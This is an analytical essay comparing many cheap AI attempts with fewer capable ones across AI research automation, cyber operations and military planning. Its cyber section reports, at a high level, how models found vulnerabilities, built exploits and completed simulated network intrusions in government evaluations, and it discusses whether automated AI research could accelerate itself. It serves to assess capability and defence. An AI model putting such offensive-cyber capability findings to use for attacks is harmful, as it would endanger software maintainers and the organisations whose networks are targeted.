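Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that don't work. The Erdős problems are extreme cases, but people who speed up the training of small language models also spend most of their time on failed ideas, as contributors to one such project told METR, according to The Decoder. A system whose failed attempts cost little could save a lot of that time.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, apply this argument to national security. They imagine six mathematicians looking for a new way to factor large numbers, which could break widely used codes. Each mathematician costs 20,000 dollars a month, and the team might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea. By the paper's estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 300 dollars per thousand, an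 AI attempt is worth making even if it's a million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea. Generous, Cook and Pruet conclude that strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing power and energy.

The arithmetic is correct if each attempt has some chance of success on its own, but thirty cents doesn't buy much reasoning. Astra's successful attempts on Erdős problems cost $47 to $1,384 each. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents could discover on such problems, and they want the US government to test this on a large scale.

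Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a cheap, fast model and a slower, stronger one to improve programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposes many changes, and Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes fewer but better suggestions. The programs that score best become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind also ran ablations on problems in matrix multiplication and sphere packing, removing one part of the system at a time. The system did worse with only a small model, and also when it couldn't build on its earlier programs. The ablations removed the stronger model but not the fast one, so they are better evidence for the value of capability than for the value of many attempts.

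*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's discoveries reduced the training time of large language models by 1 percent. The gain is small, but it came from an AI system improving AI training.

### How much research AI already does

The most detailed figures on AI's part in AI research come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code its staff merged in May 2026. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025.

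Anthropic has since divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far Claude has automated each one. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and as Tadepalli points out, it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

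OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A later OpenAI chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a more capable model led researchers to run far more AI.

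All of these figures are self-reported, and several measure use rather than results. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

Outside tests of open-ended work have gone less well. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate. But since the agents could already do the engineering, more copies of them probably wouldn't have produced acceptable research. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2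 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

METR (2026) proposes comparing people and AI agents at the same cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which human researchers become better value than agents on a given problem. Agents often find the first few improvements cheaply, so a lab might use them up to that budget and then pay people to continue.

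### Whether better AI keeps speeding up AI research

The strongest argument for a capability lead in research is that better AI helps build the next AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do all of AI research, labs will soon be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better researchers, so progress could accelerate without new chips.

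However, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In the standard model, the loop keeps accelerating only if every doubling of total research effort more than doubles AI's efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold per year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

His task model also requires that the share of tasks AI can't do shrink quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of automated researchers wait for people. If only capability improves, a lab spreads the same chips over more tasks and never gets more researchers. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, based on the growth in METR's time horizons.

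Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs together, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of cases, which is a more robust result.

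On Tadepalli's estimates, a lab that wants its AI to speed up AI research is more likely to run short of automated labor than of tasks to give it. But his efficiency measure also counts doing the same task better, so it reflects quality as well as quantity.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the loop in a different way. By their calculation, it sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes a lab's research at least 15 percent more productive. They then took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives

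$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 percent per point, even with a fourfold gain that is probably too high. So the loop was not self-sustaining on average over this period.

The average may hide a recent rise, which the paper describes as likely. If the first eight points had made research only 10 percent more productive, each of the last eight would have contributed more than 17 percent, which is above the threshold. METR (2026), written by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

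As another check, their formula for effective researchers implies that the gain per point is $\gamma$ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Even with $\gamma$ at 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. With $\gamma$ at 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The authors found no public data on this share at any lab.

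### Experiments, coordination and easy gains

Even a great many automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how much this matters from how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their spending on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. If labs readily switch to whichever is cheaper, more thinking can probably make up for fewer experiments.

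Whitfill and Wu used two reasonable methods to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, and got opposite answers. The first method counted raw compute. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that replacement is easy. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (above 1 means the two are substitutes). The second method counted experiments near the size of the best models. Because models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate was about zero. In that case, extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing, and an intelligence explosion from software alone would be implausible.

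The data aren't good enough to show which of these results is correct. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result that depends on experiments could be badly wrong if this ratio changed much over the decade.

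If experiments are scarce, the quality of researchers matters more. A lab that can test only ten proposals gains little from a thousand more, but it gains a lot from better judgment about which ten to test. Tadepalli's model leaves this out. In it, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

Trammell adds that the gains from adding researchers may eventually stop, which formulas with a constant $\lambda$ don't allow. In his example, no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify changes, make them and test them, usually several times over. Training runs also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. Better tools and coordination can raise this limit, but if they improve too slowly, automating research makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

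Identical copies lower the ceiling further. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers will eventually be able to train AI teams whose members think more differently from one another than the members of human teams do.

An acceleration can also end because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", with rapid gains where results are easy to check, followed by a slowdown when other work becomes the bottleneck. AlphaEvolve's reduction in training time is an example of a result that is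 easy to check.

### Research or everything else

A country or company might also gain more by using AI outside research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that automating ordinary work across the economy will be worth more than automating research and development. They think research accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, and that an AI that could take over whole research jobs could take over many other jobs too.

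Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the skills that improve algorithms may not be those most businesses need. So AI could get rapidly better at coding, mathematics and its own training while the rest of the economy hardly speeds up.

Davidson and colleagues, in a 2026 working paper on growth, treat automated research and broad automation as parts of one system. More capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, growth accelerates if the strengths of the research and economic loops sum to more than 1. For example, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out alone but would sustain itself alongside economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5. Broad automation could therefore pay for the experiments that automated researchers need.

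The economic loops are slower, because earning the money and building the data centers takes time. A lab with a lead of a few months has to rely on the research loop. A country competing over a decade can use both. Over that long, a rival with a slightly worse model but much wider adoption might be able to pay for more research.

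## Cyber operations

The results of hacking are often easy to check, unlike those of much research. A faulty program may crash when someone triggers the fault, and a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. This favors large numbers of cheap attempts for some of the work, but a cyber operation involves several jobs. Someone searches code for a *vulnerability* (a flaw that an attacker could use), confirms that it is real, builds an *exploit* (a program that uses the flaw) and then perhaps moves through a network for hours or days. Defenders also search for and confirm vulnerabilities, but then they have to repair them.

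The substitution ratio differs a lot between these jobs, and much of the 2026 argument over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview arose because people treated them as a single job.

### Searching for flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The later dispute centred on two of them. These were a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an outsider full control of a server, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine.

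Anthropic's search also relied on many runs. Its researchers had the model rank each project's files by how likely they were to contain bugs, then ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. It found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. So both sides accept that many searchers are better than one, but disagree about how capable each searcher has to be.

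AISLE, a security firm that sells a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, responded within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Fort, gave eight small models the part of FreeBSD's code that contained the flaw. All eight recognised it, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Fort argued that a thousand adequate models searching all the code will find more bugs than one brilliant model that must pick a few places to check.

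However, Fort's models had received the right function, an explanation of what it did and sometimes a hint about what to consider. Even with this help, only one of the eight worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another got most of it. A third, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to search for themselves.

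Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to a real search. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were frontier models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and each of the five had eight runs per file. No model described either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw correctly and completely. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the single faulty function, all three frontier models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, but no model fully described the OpenBSD flaw in more than two of its eight runs. Semgrep didn't run the same test on Mythos Preview, so the experiment shows that the search is difficult but not how much better Mythos Preview is at it.

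The runs also illustrate why running one model many times is a poor substitute for running different models. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the faulty function in all eight runs, while the cheaper Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it in all eight. Given the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven runs and Qwen in only one. A few runs of each model would have put both functions on a list to check, while a thousand runs of either model alone might not have.

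Fort then built a scanner that searched all of the code, file by file. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how, for each file, a small model writes a briefing, looks for flaws in the code and reviews its own findings over several rounds. The default model was GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest. The scanner took ten hours to search about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. All of that weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and tests of six models, cost under $100 in model fees.

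It found real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. When Fort published, the FreeBSD security team was still investigating another, which was apparently 26 years old. Five of the six models detected the Mythos flaw in at least two of three runs on the file containing it.

The scan cost less than a third of a cent per file, while a Mythos run on OpenBSD cost just under $20 on average. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing findings, the scanner could make about 7,000 attempts for the price of one Mythos run. More attempts don't help with flaws the small models can't detect at all. Of the 15 vulnerabilities AISLE had found in the encryption library OpenSSL with its full commercial system, the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

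Fort later went further, arguing in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's commercial system, which uses widely available models, matches Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, though not at exploiting them. Public advisories credited AISLE and Anthropic with three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each over the same release cycle. In OpenSSL's April release, they credited AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported first.

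These tallies show that a firm without a frontier model of its own can compete on heavily audited code. But they don't record how hard either firm searched or what it spent, and in April Anthropic was still withholding details of more than 99 percent of its findings because they hadn't been fixed. Other evidence favors the stronger model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though this comparison doesn't account for effort either. Wide coverage by cheap models seems to substitute for a good deal of capability in finding common kinds of flaw, but nobody has shown that it does so for subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD.

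### Real flaws and false alarms

A reader of Fort's first article noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it had been fixed. When Fort reran the test on the repaired code, three models reported the flaw in all three of their runs, and only one model never did. A scanner that behaved like this on 35,000 files would produce more false reports than its users could check.

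GPT-OSS-20b, the model with 3.6 billion active parameters, raised the false alarm every time when asked once, but never after several rounds of review inside AISLE's scanner. It also missed the real flaw in one run out of three. This test counted only alarms about one known flaw. Across the whole FreeBSD kernel, hundreds of findings passed the scanner's review. With help from coding assistants, AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, so it is unknown how many of the others were real.

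This is the checking cost $k$, and it can easily exceed the price of the search. Suppose an expert takes two hours per finding and charges $100 an hour. Reviewing 40 findings would cost $8,000, at least 80 times as much as the scan. Reviewing 300 would cost $60,000, three times what Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD.

For flaws that corrupt memory, an automatic detector does most of the checking. Carlini and colleagues say it perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs they reported using Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview ran the software as it searched, so it could test possible bugs before reporting them, whereas AISLE's scanner only read the code. Giving the small models the same detector would presumably remove many false alarms but cost more per file. Other flaws, such as letting the wrong users see records, don't cause a crash, so checking them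 requires reasoning about what the program should do.

People also disagree about which findings count as real. By 2 November, outside security firms had judged 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. That figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is more sceptical. He found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical in severity, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. He also notes that Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the maintainers accepted one.

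### From a flaw to a working attack

The gap between models is wider in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them. Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If both models made the same number of attempts, the substitution ratio is about 90. Fort guesses that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. At that price, and if attempts were equally long, an exploit from Opus 4.6 would cost about 18 times as much as one from Mythos Preview.

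The size of the stronger model's lead depends on the test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities on which each model had two hours per task. Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which exploited 15. At five times the price, Mythos Preview would still be the better value, but only by a factor of about two.

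The widest gap between models was on ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built from 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Every model could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview took full control of the engine for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any in the standard set-up. Each model had up to six attempts per flaw, three in each of two versions of the test, for a maximum of 246. A weaker model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt could fail all 246, so matching Mythos Preview may take a large but finite number of weaker-model attempts, or it may be impossible with any number.

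Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, although ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts from that benchmark. A later government study, the UK AISI / CAISI *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found a similar gap between the best American models and the open-weight Kimi K3. The American models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

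Weaker models did better with smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts, with eight tries each, and measured how much simulated money they could steal. Mythos Preview took $35 million, and the next best model took about $20 million, more than half as much.

Attackers need a working exploit, but Fort argues that defenders can ignore this stage because they only need to find and remove flaws, and a flaw that no longer exists can't become part of an attack. That seems right for repairs, but a working exploit also proves that a flaw is real and shows how much it matters, the two things overloaded maintainers most need to know. However, Semgrep points out that a team that keeps only the flaws its model can exploit will discard real ones.

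Attackers also can't always retry. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use a real exploit, so buyers value reliability highly. In one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only by luck. A weaker system can make up for less skill with a hundred attempts in a laboratory if one of them produces a reliable exploit, but a hundred attempts against a guarded computer are likely to raise an alarm.

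### Long intrusions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on longer operations in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, starting from access the attacker already has, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

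Others caught up quickly. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on AISI's hardest short tasks, with a success rate of 71.4 percent compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

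Models also kept making progress on The Last Ones as they used more inference compute, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI found that recent models gained disproportionately from higher limits. An extra chip is therefore worth more to the side with the better model. This makes compute and capability partly complements in this task, whereas a simple substitution ratio treats them only as substitutes.

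The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with up-to-date protections and no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

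GPT-6.2 Astra was both better and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's price is irrelevant if it can't find a way in at all. Even when a less capable model succeeds, a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per result on a job this long, because the model may need far more steps.

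A configuration mistake made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services from outside without first breaking into the exposed machines. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, and AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks.

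### What the cheap models can do

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models directly. The open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was larger on longer work. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.5, five months older. On The Last Ones, which is longer, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

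AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task that both solve every time | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Short task that both solve every time | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
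| 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |

For a short task that both models always solve, the substitution ratio is 1, and paying 45 times as much for Opus 4.5 makes no sense. On the range, the price of one Opus run buys 71 DeepSeek runs, but the extra runs help only if some of them get further than the rest. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill at a particular step or from an inability to keep a long plan going. If the problem is skill at one step, a little help from an expert or a stronger model might get the cheaper model moving again. If the problem is planning, it would need help almost continuously.

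Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released later that month, narrowed the gap on long intrusions. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models did so in 6 and 7. At those rates, six or seven Kimi runs would replace one run of the best model, though the rates rest on very few attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 produced no complete exploit in 41 tries, while the leaders succeeded about half the time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on the firm's hardest tasks, where Kimi K3 did relevant vulnerability research but never turned it into a confirmed result.

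The NCSC estimates that open models are currently 4 to 6 months behind, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. Abilities like GPT-6 Astra's could therefore be available to anyone with enough chips during 2027.

### Attackers, defenders and repairs

An attacker needs one way in, and a defender has to close all of them. Suppose a system contains 100 serious flaws and its owner finds and repairs 95. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the other five, independently, the chance of finding at least one is

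$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

The independence assumption matters a great deal here. If both sides use the same model, the attacker will probably miss the five remaining flaws too, because they are ones the model tends to miss. These shared blind spots make extra copies of a model less useful for finding flaws, but they also protect the defender from an attacker using the same model. An attacker with a better model can find flaws that the defender's model can't, and the defender won't close that gap by running more copies.

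Some attacks give the defender an advantage because they depend on several flaws at once. Mythos Preview's most elaborate browser exploit chained four vulnerabilities, and repairing any one would have broken it. If a defender has a one-half chance of repairing each flaw, only one in 16 four-flaw chains survives, though there may be thousands of possible chains. Defenders can also scan new code before they release it, as AISLE already does for OpenSSL and curl. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders in the long run for this reason, but they think attackers could gain first.

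The main obstacle for defenders is repairing flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's project had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had repaired 629. About two months earlier, Garrity had counted 26,153 candidates, and the dashboard listed 421 repairs. Between the two counts, Anthropic's models added about 57 candidates for every flaw that maintainers repaired.

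Garrity doubts even those repair figures, since Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixes at the time. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already repaired before Anthropic reported them. Each human step adds delay, as outside firms check findings before disclosure, volunteers design repairs, and users install them. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average in the project's early months, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

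More searchers, whether cheap or highly capable, lengthen this queue of unpatched vulnerabilities. AI that writes and tests repairs could shorten it, and some evidence suggests that it does where the owner controls the code. Companies used Opus 4.7 through an Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Opus 4.7 was generally available at the time, so these companies gained more from being able to approve their own repairs than they would have from a better model.

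Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw, and the patch protects only those who install it. ExploitBench recreates this situation by giving each model the vulnerable program and its patch. Slow installation therefore helps anyone whose model can write exploits, though very few people had such a model in the spring.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to let defenders work before others had an equivalent model, which it estimated in May would take 6 to 12 months. That head start is worth as much as the repairs people finish and install during it, so a defender with a slightly weaker model and a much faster repair process could well end up safer.

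To disarm an enemy in cyberspace, Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would have to succeed against nearly every unit that could retaliate, at about the same time and before anyone noticed. If the enemy had 50 separate networks and each intrusion had an independent 95 percent chance of success, all 50 would succeed only 8 percent of the time. If each had a 99.9 percent chance, all 50 would succeed 95 percent of the time. Extra copies of a system would let the attacker strike all the networks at once, but the strike would work only if each intrusion were very reliable, and no published test has measured reliability like that against defenders who fight back.

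## Military planning and command

A battle plan is harder to check than a software exploit, because the only full test is the battle. Staff can confirm that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons suit the targets, but they can't know beforehand how the enemy will react.

A planning system takes in reports, proposes courses of action (possible plans, each with its own units, weapons and timing), predicts how the enemy will respond, helps a commander choose, and revises the plan as new reports arrive.

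Large numbers of cheap systems are most useful for sorting through intelligence. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A modest program that flags vehicles makes the job manageable, and a thousand copies can each check a different image independently. Many systems can also help by proposing more plans, as long as someone can weed out the bad ones. Predicting what the enemy will do and choosing a plan depend more on judgement, and fifty forecasts that share a wrong assumption are little better than one. Speed matters most for revising plans, because even a good plan is no use if the situation has changed by the time it is ready.

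### Skill and chance

Chess gives the clearest case for capability. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point gap gives an expected score of about 0.91.

Having weaker advisers vote on each move does little to change that. Suppose a position offers two plausible moves and each adviser, independently, has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one. A majority of 101 advisers will then pick it 98 percent of the time. But if each adviser has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will pick it 2 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes the group less accurate than a single adviser in the positions its members tend to misjudge, which are the positions where a stronger opponent wins.

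Deeper search improves performance more than voting does. If it helped as much as it did in Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the compute would add 400 Elo points. But such a search requires a program with the full rules and a complete view of the board, and no army has such a program for war.

Chance also shrinks the edge. Suppose luck (the weather, a broken radio, a false report) decides a share $c$ of battles as a coin toss would, and skill decides the rest. A planner with a 400-point advantage then wins with probability

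$$0.91(1-c)+0.5c$$

If luck decides half of all battles, the better planner wins about 70 percent overall. If luck decides four-fifths, the better planner wins 58 percent, equivalent to a chess rating gap of less than 60 points. Small advantages add up over a long war. A side with a 58 percent chance in each of 25 separate battles has about an 80 percent chance of winning most of them. In a short war decided by one big opening battle, its chance of winning is only 58 percent.

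An edge of this size is also hard to detect. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that when a general claims a 70 percent chance of victory and then loses, it is hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck. A planner that wins 58 percent of its battles would have to fight roughly 300 before its record reliably stood out from chance. Governments therefore have to rely on exercises and simulations to choose between planning systems.

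Human judgment may be easier to improve on than it appears. Friedman's data on about 2,000 national security officials show that their intuitions are "overwhelmingly overconfident". A system could do better just by giving well-calibrated probabilities, and it might not need to be a frontier model.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with its own staff in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes. For the second, software teams had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That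 is about 400 times the rate. But a general on the project said that not all the AI plans would work, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the tools as about as accurate as the staff. Two of the software teams each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer needed 30 seconds to check each solution, checking all those for a single problem would take two and a half hours. Henley also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. A commander would probably gain more from that change than from another 300 options.

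The third trial used less familiar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Human staff typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The machines were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable.

This comparison favoured the machines. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with ordinary staff. The company behind that tool had reworked every spreadsheet and briefing document so that its software could read them. Since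 the Air Force didn't name the companies, outsiders can't tell how much of the winning score came from a better model and how much from better-prepared data. The DASH results compare machines with people, so they provide almost no evidence of what a frontier model would add over a cheaper one.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that units can carry out. If a system got each step right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, 67 percent of its plans would be right. At 70 percent per step, only 1 percent would be. Accuracy at each step therefore matters more as the Air Force automates more steps.

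In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of the steps in a follow-up called MASH, using tools from different companies. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that one captain said his team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. The project's director told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). One team's speed-up doesn't show whether mistakes built up from one step to the next.

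### Targeting staff

In a series of exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that gathers data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many consider that cell the most efficient in American military history.

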